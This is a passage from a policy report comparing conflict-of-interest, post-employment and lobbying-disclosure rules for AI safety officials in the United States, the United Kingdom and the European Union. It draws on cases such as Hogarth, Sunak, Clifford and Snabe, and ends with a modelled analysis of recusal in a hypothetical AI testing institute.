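Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. The Commerce Department said at the time that his appointment had always been temporary and that it would name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had taken over NIST on 30 June, became acting director of CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI still had no permanent head and that Raman was still doing both jobs.

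CAISSI formally reports to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence, both of which it needs.

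None of the laws described above would cover that kind of softening, because a White House aide who owns no shares in a developer and wants no job at one can ask CAISI to tone down a report without having any private interest in it. An informal reporting line also makes it harder to find out later who asked for what.

Publication would be some protection, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop releasing its test findings. There may be good security reasons to withhold some results, but with a complete halt, outsiders cannot compare how the centre treats different developers.

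Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making the centre a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't stop informal requests from the White House unless the law also required the centre to record them.

### Conflicts higher up the Commerce Department

In June 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen published *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, in which Everson and Pasternak reviewed the financial disclosures of 112 of the department's political appointees and identified 30, or 27%, with significant conflicts. They downloaded the forms from the news organisation ProPublica's database using a script from Anthropic's Claude, picked out what appeared to be the worst cases, and checked people's current posts and past employers in other records.

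The count is best read as a list of cases to investigate. Everson and Pasternak give no fixed test for what made a conflict significant, so another team might count 15 or 50. Many of their examples involve a former employer or client, but they don't say whether the officials recused themselves. They also have no comparable figure for earlier administrations. None of the officials they profile works at CAISI, where most technical staff aren't political appointees and so fall outside the study.

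The most important case for AI under these rules is Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to whom CAISI ultimately reported. He promised to sell his business interests within 90 days of his confirmation in February 2025 but did not finish until October. He sold his stake in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald to trusts for his four adult children. In March 2026 Cantor held $310 million of Nvidia shares. Newmark, a property company whose board includes one of his sons, has arranged more than $25 billion in data-centre deals, and Lutnick has promoted data centres while in office.

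Section 208 counts the holdings of an official's spouse and minor children but does not mention adult children. An official can therefore put a financial interest beyond the statute's reach by selling it to his adult children. A government engineer who tested her former company's model while knowingly keeping one unlisted share in the company would face more legal risk than a cabinet secretary whose adult children owned it.

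Presidents have sometimes filled such gaps with an ethics pledge, which political appointees sign when they take office. Trump revoked Joe Biden's pledge on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and does not appear to have replaced it. Public Citizen wants a new pledge that would make appointees stand aside for two years from decisions affecting a former employer or client. It also wants a single public database of waivers. OGE is the office best placed to run that database, but in March 2026 it had neither a director nor a chief of staff, according to IBTimes UK.

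## What rules bind AI officials in the United Kingdom?

Britain relies on its general rules for civil servants, ministers and members of public boards to cover AI officials. These rules can restrict people who leave government more than American law does, because a department can keep a former tester away from parts of a developer's business. But the penalties are much weaker, since breaking the rules is not in itself a crime and the main new sanction is that a former minister should hand back severance pay.

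### From AISI to a developer

AISI is part of a government department, so its employees are civil servants. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to them, including those on fixed-term contracts. Whether they need permission for a new job depends on their rank.

| Who is leaving | Jobs that need an application | For how long | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
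| Permanent secretaries and directors general | All | Two years | The Prime Minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | Usually the advice |
| Other senior civil servants | Those that meet a trigger | Two years | The department | A summary |
| Civil servants below that level, probably including most AISI testers | Those that meet a trigger | Normally one year | The department | Nothing, as a rule |
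| Ministers | All | Two years | The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards gives advice they must follow | The advice |

Special advisers follow the rules for civil servants of equivalent rank, except that all of them must apply, and a permanent secretary makes the decision. Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025).

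Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples works for AISI instead of its American counterpart, and a developer whose models she has tested for two years offers her a job. She must apply for permission to accept, because she has had official dealings with the company. She would also have to apply if the offer came from a developer whose models she had never tested, because she has seen commercially sensitive information about its competitor. There are so few frontier developers that almost any tester who wants to join one soon after leaving AISI will need permission.

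Her department could let her start the new job at once, make her wait, ban her from lobbying the government, or bar her from certain parts of the developer's work. The last option could stop her from preparing the developer's next model for AISI's tests, which American law would let her do on her first day.

She could avoid all this by spending a year at a university first. A department can extend the one-year period to two for particular junior posts, but only in exceptional cases. A post that involves testing several competitors' unreleased models looks like a good candidate for the longer period.

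The rules are supposed to stop the hope of a job from influencing an official's work, but she only has to apply before she accepts or announces the job. By then she may have been talking to the developer for months. American rules would have required her to stop working on the developer's models when the talks began. Unless AISI separately requires its staff to report approaches, her manager might learn of the talks only when she applies.

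If the department makes a departing official wait before taking a new job, it should try to find her other work. If it has none, it can consider paying her, after consulting the Cabinet Office. She is not guaranteed this money, unlike a German minister whom the government bars from taking a job.

The department must tell the developer about any conditions it attaches, but the rules set no fine for ignoring them. The rules also don't require departments to publish decisions about junior staff, so outsiders cannot use these decisions to count the testers who have joined developers or to see what the testers agreed to.

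The rules also leave out some people who work close to AI officials. The list of people who must apply includes civil servants lent to outside organisations, but it doesn't mention unpaid advisers or staff whom companies lend to the government. Members of public boards have a separate code of conduct, which covers conflicts while they are in post.

### What replaced ACOBA

Until the government closed it on 13 October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) vetted the jobs that ministers and the most senior officials took after leaving. Critics had long called it "toothless", according to Civil Service World's *Acoba abolished as McFadden sets out plans for Ethics and Integrity Commission*. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on officials, and former ministers now apply to the Prime Minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus.

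Magnus also oversees ministers' declarations of private interests and advises the Prime Minister on their conduct, according to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *Independent Adviser Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). He can therefore compare what a minister declared in office with the job she wants afterwards. The Ethics and Integrity Commission, which the government set up in the same month, reviews standards across the public sector but did not take over the vetting.

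Under the *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*, Magnus asks whether a former minister's new job could look like a reward for past favours and whether it would give the employer an unfair advantage, for example through knowledge of a competitor's trade secrets. He also considers any other concern about propriety arising from the minister's old post. He normally expects former Cabinet ministers to wait three months. He can advise a delay of up to two years and, exceptionally, call a job unsuitable.

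Former ministers also face a two-year ban on lobbying the government, though Magnus can shorten it. The ban covers any communication meant to influence a decision, wherever it takes place, so lobbying a minister at a wedding would count. Coaching a colleague who then speaks to the minister would not count unless Magnus added a condition against it.

Thomas-Symonds (2025), then the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that under a new sanction, ministers who seriously broke the appointment rules would be expected to repay their severance. Severance is normally three months of ministerial pay, which a frontier developer could easily make up. Some ministers would have nothing to repay, because the government removed severance from anyone who serves less than six months or leaves after a serious breach of the Ministerial Code (*Ethics and Integrity Commission to drive up standards across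 the public sector*).

Thomas-Symonds also gave the Civil Service Commission a role in making departments apply the rules more consistently. This may matter more for AISI than the severance sanction, because the department handles AISI testers' applications internally. The rules themselves barely changed, and Transparency International UK (2026) complained that nobody had overhauled them since 2012.

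### Entry from industry: Ian Hogarth

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the task force that is now AISI. He came under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which requires appointees to declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that conflict or might appear to conflict with their duties. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and last updated in February 2025, sets out what he agreed with the department's permanent secretary.

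| Interest | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera | He sold them |
| Shares in Faculty | He sold them, although the department considered them outside the institute's scope |
| Shares in Stability AI | He arranged to receive no personal gain from them |
| Partnership in the investment firm Plural | He kept it, but stood aside from its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope |
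| Chair of Phasecraft and several directorships | He kept them |
| Shares in companies judged irrelevant to the institute | He declared them to the permanent secretary and faced no restriction |

He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information from the institute.

Under the agreement, Hogarth received what his shares were worth when he became chair, whatever they were worth when he sold them. If he had held £1 million of shares in June 2023 and sold them a year later, when they were worth £3 million, he would have received £1 million. He therefore had nothing to gain by helping those companies while he looked for a buyer, or by delaying a sale because a secret test had gone well. An American recruit who sells her shares can normally keep any gain up to the day of sale.

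Somebody would still receive the other £2 million in this example, but the declaration doesn't name the buyers or give the dates of the sales. If an official sold cheaply to a business partner, the discount would in effect be a gift, and the partner might feel inclined to return the favour later. A fuller declaration would name the buyer and explain who got the difference.

Hogarth's ties to the investment firm Plural pose a conflict of interest that is harder to manage. An investor can profit from AI without owning part of a frontier developer, for example by backing a start-up whose product depends on a developer's next model. Hogarth's recusal covered only companies directly within the institute's scope. He had promised not to share what he learned there, but he would still know it when Plural discussed such a start-up.

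The public also has to trust the permanent secretary's judgement of what was relevant. The declaration doesn't list the shareholdings that Hogarth could keep without restriction or the companies his wife had invested in. Naming them would have let outsiders question the decision, but the couple would have lost some privacy.

The agreement shows that the government could recruit an AI investor without letting him keep a stake in Anthropic. It is a less useful model for junior engineers. Hogarth could keep his main business, whereas a researcher who leaves a developer gives up her salary and may be unable to sell her shares.

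### Exit to industry: Rishi Sunak

As Prime Minister, Sunak hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and founded the AI Safety Institute. After leaving office, he applied to become a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. ACOBA cleared both jobs in letters it last updated four days before it closed.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic found little sign that the company was rewarding him for decisions he made in office. He had never met the company one to one as Prime Minister, though he had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with other business leaders in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. ACOBA was more worried that he might appear to offer the company unfair access to the government during a debate about how to regulate AI.

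Microsoft had more at stake. While in office, Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion investment by the company and had met one to one with OpenAI, whose largest investor was Microsoft. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft also mentions an agreement, signed after he left office, that covered about £9 billion of public spending over five years. Even so, the conditions for the two jobs were almost identical.

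He must not use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government for either company, advise it on government contracts, or start any contact with the government on its behalf. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and not on policies he had shaped as Prime Minister.

The two years began when he left office in July 2024. The time limits had about nine months left when ACOBA updated its letters, and they expired in July 2026. Since then, only the ban on using privileged information has remained, although Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying by its members would still restrict him while he sits as an MP.

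Counting the restriction period from the day an official leaves office makes sense if the danger is that old information will help a new employer. It makes less sense for limiting influence, because a former prime minister may still know many of the senior officials in Whitehall after two years, even when another party is in power.

Anthropic promised in writing to keep Sunak's work separate from its lobbying and said it had internal procedures for doing so. But the letter sets no penalty if either side breaks its commitments, and the severance sanction didn't yet exist. A call from Sunak to a minister might become known if the minister reported it, but only Sunak and Anthropic would know if he gave forbidden advice in an internal meeting.

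Sunak said he would donate his pay from both jobs to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. That weakens the suspicion that he took the jobs for the money, but it does not limit what the companies gain from his contacts and reputation. A separate ACOBA *Advice Letter* (2025) covers the move to Anthropic by his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith.

### Two jobs at once: Matt Clifford

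Matt Clifford's case concerned a conflict of interest during public office. He had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the Prime Minister without pay. In 2026, while he was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, Anthropic hired him to run its relations with governments outside North America.

The risk was that Clifford might steer public money towards research that suited Anthropic, or tell the company about valuable work before its rivals heard of it. He was in no position to soften a safety report, because ARIA does not regulate AI or test developers' models.

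Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). They assessed the conflict under the code for board members and agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary in August, on the basis that Clifford would stay on as chair. The job became public on 2 September.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the overlap a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford would have a global lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a body that spent taxpayers' money on research, much of it related to AI. She asked what officials had assessed, how they would protect ARIA's commercial information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to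 manage through recusal.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the facts fitted both accounts. He stayed as interim chair, under tighter terms, for a transition due to end on 6 November.

| | August safeguards | Terms for the transition |
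|---|---|---|
| Recusal | From decisions that could benefit Anthropic | From discussions as well as decisions, including those on the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic |
| Information | Not to be used to Anthropic's advantage | The same, and ARIA must also avoid sharing sensitive information inappropriately |
| Partnerships | None mentioned | No new ones between ARIA and Anthropic |
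| Publicity and fundraising | None mentioned | He must not use the chair to promote Anthropic |
| Anthropic's public positions | None mentioned | He must consider whether they clash with his duties and report concerns |
| Monitoring | Officials keep the safeguards under review | ARIA reports to the department every fortnight |

McDonald only summarised the August safeguards, so the full versions may have contained more. If they did not, it is odd that the department accepted them without a ban on partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic when it expected ARIA's chair to stay, yet such a ban applied once he had two months left.

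McDonald defended the original decision as standard practice under the board code. He said officials had kept the safeguards under review and had wanted Clifford to be able to do the whole job. That was always going to be difficult, because ARIA's chair would miss much of its business if he left the room whenever AI funding came up. Leaving only for items that named Anthropic would still allow him to shape the field in which the company competes.

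The letter did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough, but McDonald asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest in his department. He left her questions about AI safety to Narayan, who does not appear to have published a reply. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported Onwurah's view that "questions remain".

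In 2023 the government would not let Hogarth own Anthropic shares while he chaired its AI task force, but three years later it was willing to let Clifford work for Anthropic while he chaired ARIA. This is partly because AISI tests Anthropic's models and ARIA does not. But a salary and a duty to promote the company's interests create a stronger tie than a small shareholding, and Clifford could not have given up that tie, as a shareholder can by selling shares, without leaving his job at Anthropic.

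### Meetings, messages and the 2026 review

Clifford's new job would not by itself put him on Britain's statutory lobbying register, which covers consultants who lobby for clients but not people who lobby for their own employer. According to Wingate, in *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*, the Ethics and Integrity Commission heard that the register captures only 4% to 6% of lobbying. Records that officials publish are therefore the main public source on how AI developers lobby the British government.

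Departments publish the meetings of ministers, permanent secretaries, directors general and some directors. As in Chile, they need not publish other forms of contact, such as WhatsApp messages. In evidence to the commission, Spotlight on Corruption (2026) criticised the lack of a central database, which the government says it has no money for. It also noted that civil servants' guidance on dealing with lobbyists dates from 1998, and could not tell whether anyone had updated it since. The group found one indication of what a database might cost in a tender for Scotland's new lobbying register, which put set-up at £300,000 and maintenance at £50,000 to £75,000 a year.

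Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, asked the commission for the review in March 2026, after the scandal over Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. The commission published it on 9 July. Its largest proposal would create a new lobbying register covering everyone who tries to influence policy or government contracts, and raise the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000. Lobbyists would also have to record contacts with senior civil servants and special advisers.

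The commission recommended that departments also disclose officials' exchanges on WhatsApp and other private channels. It wanted one searchable record to combine departments' disclosures with lobbyists' entries, because matching the two is now "sometimes impossible". Estimating unreported meetings, as described earlier, would become practical if both sides recorded dates and names.

A duty to disclose messages works only if officials keep them. The government documents on Mandelson contained few messages from Starmer because he had set WhatsApp to delete them automatically. Unless officials must also save their messages, those with something to hide could delete them and still comply.

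The commission also wanted the Cabinet Office to explore sanctions for breaking the appointment rules (Allott, 2026). Its chair, Doug Chalmers, told MPs that lobbying needed the most urgent action (Beyond the Vote, 2026). That priority makes sense for ministers, who have frequent, political contact with developers. For AISI, the appointment rules are probably more important, because developers have more reason to hire its testers than to lobby them.

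Expanding the register would need an act of Parliament. Departments could start disclosing messages sooner, since they already publish details of meetings without waiting for lobbyists to register. In *Ethics and Integrity Commission and Lobbying* (Thomas-Symonds, 2026), the government promised to respond to the review, but it does not appear to have done so by late November.

Even if ministers accepted every proposal on lobbying, the new records would not cover most testers, because they would extend no lower than senior civil servants and special advisers. A developer's engineer could spend a week persuading a junior tester that an alarming result was a mistake, and neither would have to report the contact.

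## What rules bind the European Union's AI Office and its experts?

The European Union can restrict a junior tester's next job for longer than Britain normally does. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which may forbid an engineer to join a developer during the two years after she leaves the office. A lenient finding is also worth more to a company in the EU than in Britain, because the Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Outsiders who help the Commission with AI face looser rules, and the best-documented disputes have been about these outsiders.

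### Joining, working and leaving

The Staff Regulations, the law that governs EU civil servants, cover the AI Office. If the engineer from the earlier examples applies there while she still owns shares in her old company, Article 11 requires her to declare any actual or potential conflict before the Commission appoints her. Article 11a then bars her from handling any matter in which a family or financial interest could impair her independence. It also forbids her to keep shares in a company under the Commission's authority if the size or kind of holding could impair her independence.

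In Washington, a lawyer could argue that a safety test has no direct effect on the value of her shares. The threat of a fine makes that argument much harder to make in Brussels. But Article 11a doesn't set a value of shares that is safe to hold, like the American $15,000, or a fixed period during which a recruit must avoid her former employer's models. That leaves much for her managers to decide.

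AI Office staff need permission for any outside activity, paid or unpaid, that is more than a hobby. According to *The Offici@l* (2026), the law firm DALDEWOLF's newsletter on the EU civil service, the Commission's 2018 rules cap outside earnings at €10,000 a year after tax and costs. Staff could probably teach an evening course, but consulting for an AI developer would create a conflict whatever the fee.

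Staff also need permission to accept gifts and favours. Even so, a director-general travelled to Qatar at other people's expense, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with third parties*. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission in 2023 how common such trips were.

Under Article 16, a departing official who wants to start at a developer on 1 May must notify the Commission by 1 April. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to work the official did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests. The Commission has 30 working days to answer, and silence counts as consent. Former senior officials are also barred, in principle, from lobbying their old institution for 12 months about matters they handled in their last three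 years (European Commission, 2022).

It is hard to predict how often the Commission would refuse a tester. The European Ombudsman has stressed that working is a fundamental right, so any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. In competition cases, the Commission has preferred narrower limits. It told the Ombudsman that former staff may never work on a case they handled or on one directly related to it. Applied to AI, this rule would clearly cover formal proceedings against a developer, but a routine evaluation of a model might not count as a case.

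The duties in Article 16 also apply by analogy to temporary and contract staff, as the European Economic and Social Committee's *Information regarding occupational activities of former senior officials* (2025) confirms. This matters for the AI Office because it has advertised for technology specialists on such contracts. Unlike a permanent official, who can stay until she retires, an engineer whose contract will end has to think about her next employer from the start.

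Enforcement is weakest for those engineers. The Commission can discipline former staff and withhold part of a retired official's pension, but a thirty-year-old who now works for a developer isn't drawing a pension yet. The Commission also relies on outsiders to notice breaches. *Authorization request*, a request for documents on the website AsktheEU, quotes the Commission as telling the Ombudsman that it follows media reports and benefits from such requests. The Commission's annual report on former staff covers only senior officials, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a junior tester's move.

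Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020) that the Commission seemed to treat the rules as a formality when officials left for lobbying jobs. Some of those officials came from DG CNECT, the department that now contains the AI Office. In November 2025, however, the Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission handled a senior competition official's move to a law firm and a company, according to MLex's *EU Commission handled antitrust official's move to law firm properly, Ombudsman rules* (2025).

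### The scientific panel and national authorities

The AI Act gives the office a panel of outside experts. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. They advise on how to evaluate general-purpose models and can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous one.

Article 68 of the Act requires these experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. During her two-year term, an expert may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. She must declare anything that people might reasonably see as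 a source of bias, including her close family's circumstances, and update the declaration when those change. If she breaks these rules, the AI Office may dismiss her.

A formal alert needs a majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, so one biased expert has little power over it. She would have more influence on an ordinary task, for which the Commission may appoint just one lead expert and two contributors. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it chooses them, so an expert can stay on the panel but be left off tasks that concern her former employer.

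Whether a researcher with ties to a developer could serve depends on the kind of tie. The regulation does not discuss the cases below, so the answers follow from its wording.

| Her tie to a developer | Does the ban on jobs and contracts apply? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A salary that ended last year | No, because the ban covers only her term | She declares it and stays off tasks about that developer |
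| Unpaid leave, with her job held open | Yes, because she is still an employee | She resigns from the company or cannot serve |
| A grant that the developer pays to her university | Probably not, if only the university signed the agreement | She declares it; the office decides how much it matters |
| A grant or consultancy agreement she signed herself | Yes, if it could affect her independence | She ends it before her term begins |
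| Shares she bought on a stock exchange | Not on its wording | She declares them; the office could still judge that she is not independent |
| Stock options from a former employer | Probably, because she holds them under a contract with the company | She gives them up or cannot serve |
| A husband who works there | No | She declares it and stays off tasks about that developer |

The third row is the weakest point. A grant can pay for a professor's whole laboratory, and she may care more about renewing it than about owning a few thousand euros of shares. Yet she could avoid the ban if her university signed the agreement on her behalf.

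The ban could also be too broad. Anyone who subscribes to a chatbot has a contract with its provider, which is presumably why the regulation covers only contracts that could affect independence. "Provider" also includes far more than the frontier developers. A university that releases its own AI system to the public might be one, so its professors might count as employees of a provider.

Panel members are paid only when they lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office requested, so most will need another job. The regulation does not stop an expert from joining a developer the day after her term ends, although she must still keep the secrets she learned. Article 16 does not apply to her, because panel members are not Commission staff. But the Commission must publish members' names, CVs and declarations, so a journalist can check an expert's ties far more easily than an AISI tester's.

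National authorities, which enforce other parts of the AI Act, have less detailed rules. Article 70 requires them to act independently, impartially and without bias, and requires their members to avoid anything incompatible with their duties. It does not require public declarations or mention shares or later jobs. National law has to cover these matters, so an inspector in one country might be allowed to keep shares that an inspector in another would have to sell.

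### Published meetings

Commissioners, their private offices and directors-general have published their meetings with lobbyists since 2014. In January 2025 the Commission extended this duty to all staff in management posts. It therefore covers the head of the AI Office and her unit managers, but not the engineers who test models. The 2014 definition of a meeting includes those that officials request, which Chile's register leaves out. It excludes chance and purely social encounters, so a conversation over dinner could go unpublished.

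Available counts show that business dominates these meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and SOMO, another research group, examined records of lobbying on EU data-centre policy and found businesses or their representatives in almost 94% of the contacts, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *No evidence of a scandal* (2026). Across all subjects, nearly 70% of the Commission's meetings were with companies or trade associations, according to Valori's *Conflitto di interessi a Bruxelles*, which also draws on Corporate Europe Observatory. Neither figure shows how often frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google met the AI Office.

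Meeting records also omit written lobbying, such as a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called a draft code for general-purpose AI "regulatory overreach." Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* later quoted the paper.

### Consultants on the code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how model makers can comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the AI Office hired a think tank and two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, to support them. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained to the Ombudsman about both consultancies.

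Kroet (2025) set out their case in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would help Microsoft bring its Copilot assistant into French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender required contractors to have no conflicting interests that could harm their work.

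The complainants said that the Commission had not answered their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission did deny a related claim that technology companies had better access to the drafting than others. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a finding on the consultancies. In an earlier case, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest before hiring the investment firm BlackRock for a study of banking rules (Keating, *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*).

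The consultancies' commercial interest is well documented, but its effect on the code is not. They did not write the text, so any bias would have had to come through their support work, such as how they presented other people's comments. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a firm that sells Copilot might want light rules, while one that sells compliance advice might prefer complicated ones.

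Companies can have a more direct role in technical standards. A developer that follows the EU's official "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act they cover. Private standards organisations write these standards, often with help from industry. Their members are not EU staff, so the Staff Regulations don't apply to them. Corporate Europe Observatory also complained about this process, and on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

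### The industrial AI envoy

The EU Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. The Commission appointed him in June 2026 to the unpaid post, which lasts until 31 March 2027. He remained chair of the supervisory board of Siemens, which had lobbied to exclude machinery from the AI Act. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that he also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek. Valori reports that he still held over $4 million of shares, including shares in the AI company C3.ai.

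Article 11 also covers special advisers, and the Commission has separate rules for appointing them. Under those rules, which four campaign groups quoted in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), a commissioner must ensure that there is "no conflict of interest" between an adviser's duties and outside activities. The groups argued that no safeguard could make Snabe's position compatible with this requirement.

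The European Commission defended its choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, saying it had assessed him thoroughly beforehand and needed experience that it did not have to the same extent in-house. Snabe suspended several roles, including those at Google Cloud and C3.ai, and the Commission promised safeguards for his return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). The Commission also said that his report would be public, but it withheld some documents about his appointment from members of the European Parliament and from Politico.

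The groups received no answer to their June letter. On 10 September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the lack of a reply, as MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reported. In November she opened a second inquiry into whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any conflict of interest, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. She had reached no finding on that question by late November.

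By then Snabe had a plan ready. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that it would triple Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to 15% and remove regulatory barriers to industrial AI. More computing capacity means more data centres, which need the kind of power equipment Bloom Energy sells, and Siemens would benefit from lighter rules on industrial AI. This doesn't prove that he wrote the plan for their benefit, since plenty of people without shares want the same things. But recusal could hardly have worked, because almost everything in his remit affects Siemens. The Commission could have heard his views as the chair of Siemens without making him its envoy.

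The European Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* reports that EU institutions followed Anjinho's proposals for a solution in 89% of cases. A critical finding would therefore have influence, but it might come after Snabe's term has ended.

### The joint ethics body

In May 2024 eight EU institutions and advisory bodies agreed to create a joint body to write common minimum ethical standards for their members, meaning politicians and other political appointees. Five independent experts would contribute and could, if asked, give opinions on individual declarations, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament signs up for new EU Body for Ethical Standards*.

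Parliament then held up the agreement on 14 May 2025, when its constitutional affairs committee rejected a report that would have put it into practice (Genovese, 2025, *European Parliament blocks new EU transparency rules*). The centre-right European People's Party and groups further to the right won the vote by 17 to 13. Wahl (2025) wrote that Parliament might instead reform its own internal procedure and then decide whether to end the agreement. In September 2026, the Commission's website still listed all the institutions as participants, but the body does not appear to have issued any common standards.

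If it starts work, it could set rules for the commissioner in charge of AI. Its remit doesn't cover the AI Office's engineers or the scientific panel, and it probably wouldn't cover an unpaid special adviser such as Snabe.

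## What would rules fitted to AI institutes and frontier developers look like?

A code for an AI institute would rely less on recusal than most codes do. It would bar testers from owning shares in any developer, require a colleague to recheck part of every test, and limit testers' later jobs according to what each had seen. The institute would also need help from the developers, which know about job offers and shareholdings that it can't easily discover.

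The rules would need to account for how small the field is. Testers have only a handful of likely employers, and many own unlisted shares in those companies. An institute also struggles to replace anyone who has to step aside because of a conflict.

British and American institutes also test models only with the developers' agreement. The American order of June 2026 makes 30 days of early access voluntary, and earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An institute that has to bargain for access will hesitate to ask developers for much else.

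### Who is left after recusal

A hypothetical institute has 30 testers: eight from developer A, seven from B, six from C and nine from universities, government or other industries. Five of the 30 test for biological risks, of whom three came from A, one from B and one from a university. The institute's code bars recruits from testing their former employers' models. Recusal works for the institute as a whole, because 22 testers can still examine A's models, but it fails for biological risks, where only two can.

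| Work | Testers left, of 30 | Biology testers left, of 5 | Testers left if all recruits from developers kept their shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing A's model | 22 | 2 | 9 |
| Testing B's model | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Testing C's model | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| Testing a model from D, where nobody used to work | 30 | 5 | 9 |
| Writing a testing standard for every developer | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Recusal looks manageable in the first column, since at least 22 people can test any one model. The biology column is more worrying, because A's model gets two specialists instead of five. The last column shows what happens if the institute is cautious about shares. A recruit who still owns part of A gains when a rival gets a bad report, so she is recused from testing every developer's models. If recruits sell their shares, the institute has more than twice as many people for each test.

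Recusal breaks down in the bottom row. A standard that applies to every developer affects A, B and C, so all 21 recruits from those companies have a conflict. Of the nine people who remain, only one knows the biology. The same thing happens when the institute ranks models against each other or decides how much access to demand from the whole industry.

One option is to separate advice from decisions by having the 21 submit written advice and the nine vote. Readers would then know what the former employees of each developer had argued for. Mixing people from rival companies also helps a little, because people from company B will object to a clause that favours company A. It won't guard against a belief they all share, such as that an expensive test is unnecessary.

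A time limit on recusal greatly reduces the number of staff who are recused at once. If recusal lasts one year and testers stay for four, then once hiring is spread evenly over time, only about a quarter of the recruits are recused at any time. That is about five of the 21, which leaves 25 people to write a standard. A new institute doesn't get this benefit, because its recruits all arrive together, just when it has to write its first standards. A tester's loyalty to her old team may well last longer than a year, too.

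### Five rules for the institute

No government appears to have adopted a full code of this kind for AI testers. Other sectors have versions of each rule, so most of what follows is inference from them.

| Rule | Existing rule or proposal | Inference for AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on developers' shares | The US Food and Drug Administration applies one to companies it regulates | Cover every frontier developer and its largest investors |
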